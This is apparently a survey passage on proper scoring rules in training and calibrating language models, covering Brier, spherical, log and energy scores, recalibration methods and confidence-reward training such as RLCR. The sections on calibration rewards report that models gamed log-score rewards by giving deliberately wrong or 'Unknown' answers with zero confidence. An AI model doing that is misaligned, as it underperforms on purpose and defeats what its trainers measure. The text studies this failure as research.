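Think lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, which maximises the log score, a proper scoring rule. Training on a proper score makes a model match its examples, however narrow they are, and Think's 2.3 million examples came from two other models. One was DeepSeek-R1, which its developers had trained with reinforcement learning, so some of Think's concentration may come from the rewards used to train that model. Turning off the written reasoning did not restore the diversity, although it lowered accuracy on mathematics and code by 18 to 32 points.

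RL-Zero kept almost all of its diversity, but this is compatible with the explanation based on linear rewards. That explanation covers only the direction in which reward pushes a model, and a short training run may stop far from the optimum. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the RL-Zero versions were right in 49% to 61% of single attempts, compared with 56% for the base model, so training had not moved them far. The Instruct version lost a great deal of diversity on the same problems, with reinforcement learning alone removing 37% of the base model's diversity. Distance in meaning also doesn't measure how probability is spread over answers, since a model can vary its explanations while always reaching the same answer.

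Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. The Think version solved 93% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, up from 56% for the base model, but every version solved 94% to 97% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Post-training had mostly moved probability toward correct answers that the base model could already find, which is desirable for mathematics problems. This need not harm calibration. A model that assigns its answers a probability of 0.93 and is right 93% of the time is sharper than before and still calibrated.

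Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct outputs only, to estimate how much of the loss came from removing errors. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from removing errors. On IFEval, which tests whether outputs follow formatting instructions, 83% remained. In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, but a language model judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. On PRISM, which covers contested opinions and values, Think lost 78% of its diversity. This loss is harder to justify because there is no answer key to show that the missing views were mistakes.

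### Borrowing the base model's confidence

One way to repair calibration is to train on the log score again, through supervised fine-tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) did this with Qwen3 models, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. For problems that need generated answers, it trained the models on their own correct solutions. The average ECE was 0.034, against 0.135 for models that received more reinforcement learning instead. DPO gave results similar to those of reinforcement learning.

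A fix that takes less compute is to rescale the model's probabilities with a single temperature, leaving its parameters unchanged. Choosing that temperature usually requires questions with known answers. DACA, an earlier method, needs only unlabelled questions and the base model. It chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's, using only questions on which the two models give the same top answer. When they disagree, the base model's confidence is in a different answer, so matching it tends to make the post-trained model underconfident.

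Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, found a way to use the disagreements too. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and one can read off a provisional answer after each. Their method, Dual-Align, finds the layer at which the two models' provisional answers diverge most suddenly. From that layer on, it measures how evenly the model's support for its answer is spread across the layers, and chooses a temperature that makes this spread resemble the base model's. The more sudden the divergence on a question, the more weight this criterion gets relative to DACA's. On multiple-choice questions, ECE changed as follows:

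| Model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |

For Gemma-3-27B, DACA reduced ECE from 0.238 to 0.168, and Dual-Align reduced it to 0.052. Dual-Align's advantage over DACA is smaller when measured by Brier score. For Qwen2.5-14B, the Brier score was 0.388 before correction, 0.329 with DACA and 0.326 with Dual-Align, so DACA, the simpler method, provided most of the improvement.

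Both methods require access to the base model to set the temperature, and Dual-Align also requires access to its layers, so outsiders can't use either method on most commercial models. The base model must also be calibrated on the kind of question being asked. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models often aren't calibrated when they reason before answering, so a reasoning model may have no suitable reference. *BaseCal* (2026) goes beyond multiple choice to trivia questions and uses the post-trained model's internal states instead of rescaling its probabilities, but it also relies on the base model's calibration.

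A single temperature also can't restore the whole distribution. Suppose post-training has sharpened the parcel probabilities from 0.6 for Leeds, 0.3 for York and 0.1 for Hull to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The temperature that brings them closest to the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about 2.5, and it gives 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14. Leeds is nearly right, but York is too low and Hull is too high. If post-training had put Hull ahead of York, no temperature could reverse the order, and the user would still call Hull before York.

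## Can other proper scoring rules replace the log score in training?

Since all strictly proper rules have the same optimum, a developer could in principle train a language model with the Brier or spherical score instead of the log score. Both are bounded, so one very surprising token can't dominate the loss. The obstacle is that both require summing the squared probabilities of every possible text.

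### Scoring one token at a time

In their 2024 paper, Shao and colleagues avoid the sum by applying the score to each next-token prediction separately. Write pₜ(v) for the probability that the model gives to token v at position t, after reading the real text up to that point, and xₜ for the token that actually comes next. The losses for one training text are

Brier: −Σₜ [ 2pₜ(xₜ) − Σᵥ pₜ(v)² ],

spherical: −Σₜ pₜ(xₜ) / √(Σᵥ pₜ(v)²).

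The inner sums run over the vocabulary, perhaps 32,000 tokens, and the model already computes all of those probabilities.

After any beginning of a text, a strictly proper rule has its lowest expected loss only when the model reports the true next-token distribution. The expected loss over whole texts adds up these losses, so it is lowest when every next-token distribution is right, which makes the probabilities of whole texts right too.

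Away from this optimum, scoring tokens is not the same as scoring whole outputs, except under the log score. Suppose the model gets the first token right, but after "From" it gives "Leeds", "the" and "York" probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 instead of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The squared error is 0.02. Since 40% of texts start with "From", this adds 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 to the expected token-level loss, but a Brier score over complete outputs would add only 0.4² × 0.02 = 0.0032. For a beginning that occurs once in a million texts, the token-level loss would weight the error by one in a million and the Brier score over complete outputs by one in a trillion, so the latter would give a model almost no training signal about the later parts of long texts. The token-level loss avoids this problem, but it differs from a Brier score over answers because it counts errors about wording as well as errors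 about the city.

The same factorisation works when a developer already knows what probability each output should have. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) arranges the possible outputs in a tree of shared beginnings, calculates the next-token probabilities at each branch and fine-tunes the model to match them. Fine-tuning on sampled outputs takes roughly ten times as many updates, because each sample contains much less information about the distribution.

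### Smoothing under a bounded score

Developers of translation models often use label smoothing to prevent overconfidence. They deliberately train toward a mixture of the true distribution and a uniform one, replacing each true probability qᵢ with (1 − ε)qᵢ + ε/m, where m is the number of possible tokens and ε is often around 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the three cities' probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become about 0.57, 0.30 and 0.12.

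The usual technique works only with the log score. Shao and colleagues extend it to any scoring rule S with what they call score smoothing:

S^ε(p, i) = (1 − ε) S(p, i) + (ε/m) Σⱼ S(p, j).

The expected value of this score is the one S would have if outcomes followed the smoothed distribution. If S is strictly proper, the best report is therefore the smoothed distribution.

In practice, the bounded scores give little incentive to smooth. Shao and colleagues give an example with 100 tokens, one of which is certain to come next, and ε = 0.1. The smoothed target gives that token a probability of 0.901 and each of the others 0.001.

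| Report | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed target | −0.7778 | 0.8119 | 0.9011 |
| All probability on the certain token | −∞ | 0.8020 | 0.9010 |

The penalty for ignoring the smoothing is infinite under the log score, but only about 0.01 under the Brier score and 0.0001 under the spherical score. Shao and colleagues therefore add a log term for every token whose probability falls below ε/m. This term is zero at the smoothed target, so it doesn't change the optimum.

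The experiments tested translation into English on small datasets of TED talks in ten languages. A model trained with the label-smoothed log score had an average BLEU of 33.91. Fine-tuning it with the Brier score lowered this to 33.63 without score smoothing and to 33.80 with it. The Brier score improved on the original model only when a log term was added, which raised the average to 34.49.

### What the experiments found

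Shao and colleagues first trained models from scratch on English-to-German translation, English-to-French translation and summarising news articles. Models trained with the log score converged fastest and gave the best results on all three tasks. The spherical score came second and the Brier score last. The other training settings came from earlier work that used the log score, so settings chosen to suit the other two scores might narrow the gap.

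Fine-tuning gave a different result. The researchers took an earlier checkpoint of a translation model trained with the log score and switched to the alternative scores for the remaining steps, keeping the total number of steps the same. They also used the alternative scores to train LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on 52,000 instruction-following examples. The table shows BLEU scores, with the LLaMA rows averaged over four translation directions.

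| Model and task | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, English to German | 27.61 | 28.01 | 28.07 |
| Transformer, English to French | 41.92 | 42.50 | 42.09 |
| LLaMA-7B | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |

Training with the alternative scores also improved LLaMA-7B's summaries as measured by ROUGE, which is based on word overlap with a reference summary. Averaged over three versions of ROUGE, the gain was 3.0 points with the Brier score and 1.9 with the spherical score. (The paper attributes the three-point gain to the spherical score in its text, but its figures show that the gain came from the Brier score.) On a set of open-ended questions, models trained with the alternative scores did better overall, especially at extraction and reasoning, while the model trained with the log score was better at writing and role-play.

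These results don't show that the models' uncertainty improved. The translations and summaries came from beam search, so the tests measured the quality of one highly probable output. Nobody grouped sampled outputs into answer classes and compared the classes' probabilities with accuracy. The one test of the probabilities themselves gave a mixed result. During fine-tuning on English-to-German translation with either alternative, the Brier and spherical scores both improved on test data but the log score became much worse, even though all three rules are strictly proper.

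Shao and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to train text generators with a scoring rule other than the log score. Earlier researchers, however, had used a family of losses called α-entmax to train text generators that can give a token a probability of exactly zero. Shao and colleagues prove in an appendix that these losses are equivalent to a generalised Brier score whenever the right token has a probability above zero, which complicates their claim to be first.

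### Why rules with the same optimum produce different models

One reason is the size of the gradients. A model computes a raw score for each token, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. Let p be the probability of the token that actually came next, and let N² be the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. Raising that token's raw score slightly improves the three scores at the following rates:

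- log: 1 − p;
- Brier: 2p(1 + N² − 2p);
- spherical: (p/N)(1 − p²/N²).

An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens the rates are about 1 for the log score, 0.0056 for the spherical score and 0.00006 for the Brier score. The three scores converged in the same order in the experiments. Common optimisers rescale gradients, so the real differences in speed are much smaller than these ratios. Still, Shao and colleagues suggest that larger gradients help the log score early in training.

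In a trained model, the scores differ most on tokens that the model considers very unlikely. Suppose that only two tokens are possible:

| Probability of the right token | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The log score has its largest gradient where the model is most wrong, while the other two scores have almost none there. Fine-tuning with the Brier score therefore mostly adjusts the probabilities of plausible tokens that are nearly tied, and lets the probabilities of rare tokens drift. This could explain why BLEU rose while the log score fell, since beam search seldom chooses a token with a probability of 0.001, but real text sometimes contains one.

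Limited capacity is another reason. Strictly proper scoring rules are guaranteed to share only their optimum, the true distribution, and a model that can't reach it must approximate it. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a model can represent only the two distributions below. The last two columns show how much worse each one scores than the true distribution.

| Report (Leeds, York, Hull) | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
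|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.349, 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.37 |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.06 |

Training with the Brier or spherical score would favor the report that practically rules out Hull, while training with the log score would favor the one that keeps Hull but understates Leeds. This is a serious drawback of bounded scores for a user who wants to know about the third possibility. The same property is useful when a rare token is a typing error or a bad translation, because the log score makes the model use capacity on such noise too.

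Different scoring rules also give different results when the outcome is just yes or no. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained models to forecast real-world events using five proper scoring rules as rewards. The model trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score and AUROC, but the one trained with the log score had the lowest calibration error.

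A recent follow-up tests the Brier score on a different kind of text generator. A language flow starts with a random vector for every position in the text and refines all of them together over many steps. At each step it predicts token probabilities and moves each vector toward the average of the tokens' vectors, weighted by those probabilities. Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, continued training the same small pretrained models with either the log or the Brier score, keeping the token vectors fixed. These are the results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages:

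| Measure | Log | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's perplexity on the generated text | 53.6 | 34.9 |
| Model's own perplexity on real text (upper bound) | 38.4 | 41.6 |
| Repeated four-token sequences | 5.1% | 9.8% |

The generated text became easier for another model to predict, but it was also more repetitive, and the model's own predictions of real text got worse. On a second dataset of short texts, GPT-2's perplexity on the generated text fell from 89.9 to 80.1 and the model's own perplexity on real text rose from 46.4 to 55.5, though repetition did not increase. By a second estimate of the model's perplexity, which is not a true bound, training with the Brier score did slightly better on OpenWebText and worse on the other dataset.

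Low GPT-2 perplexity on a model's output is weak evidence that the model has a better distribution. Lowering the log-trained model's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.9 reduced GPT-2's perplexity on that model's OpenWebText output from 53.6 to 26.9, below the 34.9 for the Brier-trained model at temperature 1. Like the translation results, these experiments did not test calibration over answers.

### Losses that sharpen on purpose

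Some researchers have deliberately given up calibrated probabilities. *Beyond MLE* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) argues that a translation model needs only the best translation, so it need not learn the whole distribution. The paper considers losses of the form −f(p), where p is the probability the model gives the training text and f is any increasing function. The log score uses f = log, which is concave, so each further increase in probability improves the score by less. This discourages the model from putting all its probability on one output. The paper proves that if f is convex, the optimum puts all the probability on the most probable output.

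For the parcel, that output is "York", although Leeds has twice the total probability. A perfectly trained model would always name the less likely city. Exact search also returns "York", but training with a convex loss also removes the alternatives from the model.

Convex losses are also hard to train with. If the loss applies a function f to the probability p of a whole sentence, its gradient is proportional to p × f′(p), and p is nearly zero, especially early in training. Under the log score, f′(p) = 1/p, which cancels the p. The slope of a convex function stays bounded as p approaches zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Shao and colleagues therefore apply a convex function to log p, which gives a loss between the log loss and a convex loss. They prove that the resulting optimum has no more entropy than the true distribution and gives at least as much total probability to the n most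 probable outputs, for every n.

The square root is a simple case, since √p = e^(½ log p). The optimal probabilities are then proportional to the squares of the true probabilities, which is the distribution produced by sampling from the true one at a temperature of 0.5. If each city had only one wording, the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

Sharpening makes more sense for models that can't represent the true distribution. Non-autoregressive models generate all the words of a translation at once, so the choice of one word can't depend on the choice of another. Suppose 60% of translators write "thank you" and 40% write "many thanks". Maximum-likelihood training gives "thank" and "many" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 as the first word, and "you" and "thanks" the same probabilities as the second, so 48% of samples are "thank thanks" or "many you". A model that puts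 all its probability on "thank you" avoids these errors. *Beyond MLE* reports gains of more than 9 BLEU points for some non-autoregressive models.

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes losses based on total variation as a response to the sensitivity of maximum-likelihood training to small perturbations in the data. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. But a training text shows only one next token at each position, not the distribution it came from. If the model gives that token probability p, the distance between its prediction and a distribution with everything on that token is 1 − p. Minimising this distance directly is the same as maximising the linear score, which leads the model to put all the probability on Leeds. TaiLr (Ji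 and colleagues, 2023) uses total variation less directly, by changing how much weight each token gets in the log loss.

These methods also raised BLEU in the 2024 comparison by Shao and colleagues. On English-to-German translation, training with the log score gave a BLEU of 27.61, compared with 27.80 for the convex loss, 27.95 for TaiLr and 28.01 for the Brier score. The convex loss achieved nearly half of the Brier score's gain even though its optimum is deliberately too sharp, so a higher BLEU is no evidence that the Brier score makes probabilities more accurate.

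### Models that can't compute a likelihood

The log score can't be computed for some models. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao et al., 2025) describes CALM, a system that writes several tokens per step. A separate network, an autoencoder, compresses each chunk of K tokens into a vector and can recover the tokens with over 99.9% accuracy. The language model predicts the next vector instead of the next token. There are infinitely many possible vectors, so the model can't list a probability for each. Instead, it takes the preceding text and random noise as input and outputs one sample vector, which varies with the noise.

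CALM learns with the energy score, which needs only samples and the distances between them. For a predicted distribution P and an observed vector y, the score, as a reward, is

S(P, y) = E‖x′ − x″‖^α − 2E‖x − y‖^α,

where x, x′ and x″ are independent samples from P, E means the average over such samples and ‖·‖ is distance. The score is higher when samples lie close to the observed vector, but also when they lie far from each other. Without the term for spread, the best strategy would be to output the same vector every time.

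The energy score is closely related to the Brier score. Suppose the vectors for Leeds, York and Hull all lie at distance 1 from each other. The average distance between two samples is then the chance that they name different cities, 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ², and the average distance from a sample to the right city i is 1 − pᵢ. Subtracting twice the second average from the first gives the energy score, 2pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ² − 1, which is the Brier reward minus 1. When the distances vary, the energy score penalizes a wrong answer less if its vector is closer to that of the right answer.

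The score is strictly proper for any α between 0 and 2, but not at 2, where it reduces to −2 times the squared distance between y and the average of the samples. A model that always outputs the average vector then scores as well as one with the right spread. In the experiments, training worked at values of α from 1 to 1.75, with the best result at 1, and failed completely at 2, consistent with the theory. It also failed at 0.75, which the paper attributes to exploding gradients. Jiang and colleagues say they score token probabilities because of a similar ambiguity, in which quite different probabilities can produce the same average vector.

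CALM estimates the score at each step by drawing 8 vectors from the model and 100 from the autoencoder, which maps each chunk to a distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. The loss is twice the average distance between the two sets, minus the average distance between pairs of the model's samples. Using 2 model samples instead of 8 reduced training compute by 18% but gave a worse model, while using 12 increased compute by 13% and barely improved the model.

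Perplexity also requires likelihoods, so evaluation needs a substitute. Shao and colleagues draw two samples from the model, add 1 for each sample that matches the real continuation, and subtract 1 if the samples match each other. The average of this score is exactly the Brier reward. Honest sampling on the parcel question gives 0.46 + 0.46 − 0.46 = 0.46, while always answering "Leeds" gives 0.60 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.20. Their metric, BrierLM, is 100 times the geometric mean of the results for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens.

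| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²⁰ operations) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-S | 281 million | 6.6 | 6.05 |
| CALM-M | 371 million | 3.7 | 5.72 |
| Transformer-L | 849 million | 22.5 | 8.98 |
| CALM-XL | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 8.53 |

With four tokens per vector, CALM-M performed almost as well as the smallest ordinary model and used 44% less training compute, because it takes fewer steps. With one token per vector, CALM needed more compute than an ordinary model and performed worse. The one-token result is the closest comparison between the energy score and the log score, although CALM also predicts vectors instead of tokens.

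BrierLM closely tracked the log loss as ordinary models trained (correlation −0.966), but those models were all trained on the log score. In the earlier translation experiments, the Brier and log scores moved in opposite directions once the training loss changed, so the correlation may not hold for CALM. BrierLM also covers at most four tokens at a time and doesn't group outputs by meaning, so a good score is only weak evidence of calibration over whole answers.

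CALM can't compute the probability of any output, so anyone who wants its answer distribution has to estimate it from sampled frequencies. Shao and colleagues note that common reinforcement-learning methods can't be used directly either, because they raise the log probability of rewarded responses.

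## Can a scoring rule in the reward teach a model to state its confidence correctly?

A model trained only for correctness ends up answering "Leeds" every time, and nothing in its responses tells the user that Leeds is right only 60% of the time. One remedy is to make the model write that number down and to score it. Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and ends with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

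c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual correctness reward. The second is the Brier loss on a yes/no question, namely whether the model's own answer is right. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 0.6, they earn 0.84 and −0.36.

### Why honesty is the best policy

Suppose an answer is right with probability p. The squared error then averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

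p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, if "Leeds" has a 0.6 probability of being correct, its expected reward is 0.36 at a stated confidence of 0.6 but only 0.27 at 0.9. "York", with a probability and stated confidence of 0.3, has an expected reward of 0.09.

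The second half of this result could easily have been false, because a model can get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "Paris", with a confidence of 0. The table gives the expected reward for several answers, each with an honest confidence.

| Answer (confidence) | Brier only | Correctness + Brier | Log only | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
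| Leeds (0.6) | −0.24 | **0.36** | −0.67 | −0.07 |
| York (0.3) | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.61 | −0.31 |
| Hull (0.1) | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| Paris (0) | **0** | 0 | **0** | **0** |

Only the RLCR column puts Leeds first.

The same reward also follows from the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, which deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Multiplying the payoffs by 1 − t keeps them bounded, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the model answers only when its confidence q exceeds t, a right answer earns q − q²/2 on average and a wrong one loses q²/2. Both values are exactly half the RLCR reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward by this kind of averaging. A high RLCR reward therefore means that the stated confidence would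 serve users with many different tolerances for error.

### Why the log score fails here

With the log score in place of the Brier score, an honest model earns

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is about −0.07 for Leeds and 0 for Paris, so the model does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, put the break-even point at about a 0.65 probability that the model's best answer is right. Below that, the model does better by answering wrong on purpose.

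Giving correctness a larger weight λ shrinks the problem but can't remove it. The slope of the honest reward is λ + log(p/(1 − p)), which is negative for any λ when p is close enough to 0. The reward falls as p rises from 0 to about 0.27 when λ = 1, and from 0 to about 0.005 when λ = 5.3.

Tan and colleagues give a general condition. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, and suppose that honesty is optimal. An honest model earns p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), and the slope of this expression is

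f(p) − g(p) + p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p).

The last two terms cancel because honesty is optimal. Better answers therefore always raise the expected reward, as long as a right answer never receives less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. The log score violates this condition badly. At a confidence of 1%, a right answer receives −3.6 and a wrong one −0.01. Under RLCR, the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at confidence q is 2q, which is never negative. Doubling the weight on the Brier term changes the difference to 4q − 1, which is negative when q is below 0.25.

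RLCR thus gives the Brier term the largest weight the condition allows, which weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to the plain correctness reward but only 0.02 to the RLCR reward. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, points out that the lowest RLCR reward for a right answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one. It tries a weight of one third on the Brier term so that every right answer earns more than any wrong one.

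To test whether models learn to answer wrongly on purpose, Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. With the Brier term, the model reached 34% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. With the log term, it learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 on nearly every question, which gave it perfect calibration and no accuracy. On HotpotQA, however, the log version was only 2.6 points less accurate than RLCR, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate errors.

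Tan and colleagues did see them on real questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, and split the test questions by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
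| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Training with the two rewards that break the condition by a wide margin reduced accuracy, proportionally more on harder questions, as the theory predicts. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards drove accuracy to almost zero. The reward in the last row is equivalent to one with a weight of 5.3 on correctness, so the model has an incentive to answer wrongly only when its best answer has less than about a 1.3% chance of being right.

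The milder result on HotpotQA may partly reflect the test questions Damani and colleagues used. Their training questions often lacked evidence, but their test questions included all of it, so few test questions would have led the model to give up. Their model was also larger.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee good training either. Tan and colleagues also tried a hybrid reward of q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one, which meets the condition and penalizes confident errors without limit. It lowered accuracy only slightly on HotpotQA, but on the easy DeepMath problems accuracy was 33%, compared with 53% for the plain correctness reward.

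### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of the modified HotpotQA questions. The algorithm sampled 32 responses per question and applied no penalty for diverging from the starting model. The "elsewhere" columns average results over six other datasets, which cover trivia, common sense, mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier loss | ECE | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
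|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, with token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Compared with the correctness reward, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. But that baseline is easy to beat, because the model trained with the correctness reward was never trained to state a confidence. The researchers appended a request for a number to its finished response. Its scores match those of a model that gives 100% confidence every time: 37% of its answers are wrong, its ECE and Brier loss are both 0.37, and its AUROC is 0.50.

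The separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict whether the first one's response is right, is a better test of RLCR. On HotpotQA it came close to RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 and nearly the same Brier loss. RLCR's clearest advantage is on the other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68, compared with the classifier's 0.58. RLCR also doesn't need a second model.

A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62.1% confidence has an ECE of 0 and a Brier loss of 0.235. RLCR's loss of 0.21 is only a little lower, so most of its improvement over the correctness reward comes from no longer claiming certainty, and a smaller part comes from telling right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence does vary from question to question, and is often between 0.4 and 0.8. On unfamiliar datasets, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.21, which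 Damani and colleagues acknowledge is still large.

The mathematics runs used 15,000 problems with numerical answers. Averaged over three mathematics test sets, models trained with RLCR and with the correctness reward both answered about 73% of problems correctly, and RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier also reached 0.10 and ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR's written analyses of mathematics were generic, so the researchers trained another version that first learned from 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This version matched the classifier's AUROC and had an ECE of 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, against 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. It often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

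Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the RLCR-trained model answered HotpotQA questions without the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09 and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-trained model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The size of the effect depends on the starting model. In similar runs with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the correctness reward. With Qwen3-8B, it reached only 0.23, compared with 0.36. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the algorithm learns only from confidences the model writes during training. This may limit the effect, because a model that almost always writes "95%" at the start of training gives the reward few chances to reinforce "40%".

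The stated confidences can also improve the answers. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher average accuracy across seven datasets than a plain majority vote. Weighting by the probability of the response worked less well.

### Training the confidence without rewarding the answer

A developer who is satisfied with a model's answers could train only its confidence. Rewarding the whole response for calibration is a dangerous way to do this, as the table of expected rewards shows. When Damani and colleagues tried it on their correctness-trained model, accuracy fell to zero while the Brier loss and ECE became perfect. Tan and colleagues got accuracies near zero on all four of their datasets, with both the log score and the Brier score.

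*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) prevents the model from gaining reward by choosing a worse answer. The model generates its answer first, and the method then holds that answer fixed. The model writes a confidence from 0 to 10, and training adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens in that number. Training therefore can't change p, the probability that the answer is correct, which makes the log score safe to use. The method also limits how close the stated confidence, as a probability, can come to 0 or 1, so that the penalty stays finite.

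With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal states, had a slightly lower ECE (0.019) and a lower AUROC (0.82). The training carried over unevenly to multiple-choice questions. On medical questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but on common-sense questions it stayed near 0.29, though AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

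SaySelf, a 2024 method by Xu and colleagues, also leaves correctness out of the reward. According to Yu and colleagues, it first fine-tunes the model on confidences derived from how well its sampled answers agree, then applies reinforcement learning to the stated confidence. The reward in the second stage uses the Brier score.

It is unclear whether it is better to train answers and confidence together. Damani and colleagues trained a version of their model with the Brier reward on the analysis and confidence alone. It kept its accuracy and reached an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, or that training for each goal helps with the other.

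Yu and colleagues found the opposite order when they trained three models with each method and tested them on four question sets. Rewarding Doubt had the higher average AUROC on all three models (0.78 against 0.70 for Llama, 0.76 against 0.70 for Qwen and 0.80 against 0.68 for Mistral) and the lower average ECE on two. The test put RLCR at a disadvantage, because it trained with paragraphs of evidence and then had to answer without them. However, the Mistral model trained with Rewarding Doubt declined to answer 34.5% of the HotpotQA questions, and its accuracy on one set of search-engine questions was 19%, compared with 39% for RLCR. A model's answers can change after training even if they were held fixed during it, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the stated confidence.

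### Does the number stay the same when the answer does?

Yu and colleagues object that a model's stated confidence depends on the surrounding text, when it should depend only on the answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLCR and sampled eight responses per question. In one example, three responses gave the same correct song title, "Take It Easy", with different confidences. Across 1,000 HotpotQA questions, confidence varied widely among responses that meant the same thing, and it did not correspond to how many responses agreed. Even for a single fixed answer, the model assigned substantial probability to several confidence values. They conclude that such training calibrates how the model reports confidence, not its uncertainty over answers, and propose rewarding agreement among sampled answers instead.

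Damani and colleagues had checked the same property and reached a more favourable conclusion. They kept the reasoning and answer fixed, sampled the analysis repeatedly, and found that the confidence usually changed little. Averaging the confidences from several analyses reduced the Brier loss only modestly. When they sampled new reasoning each time, the confidences varied noticeably more, though some of those responses also gave different answers.

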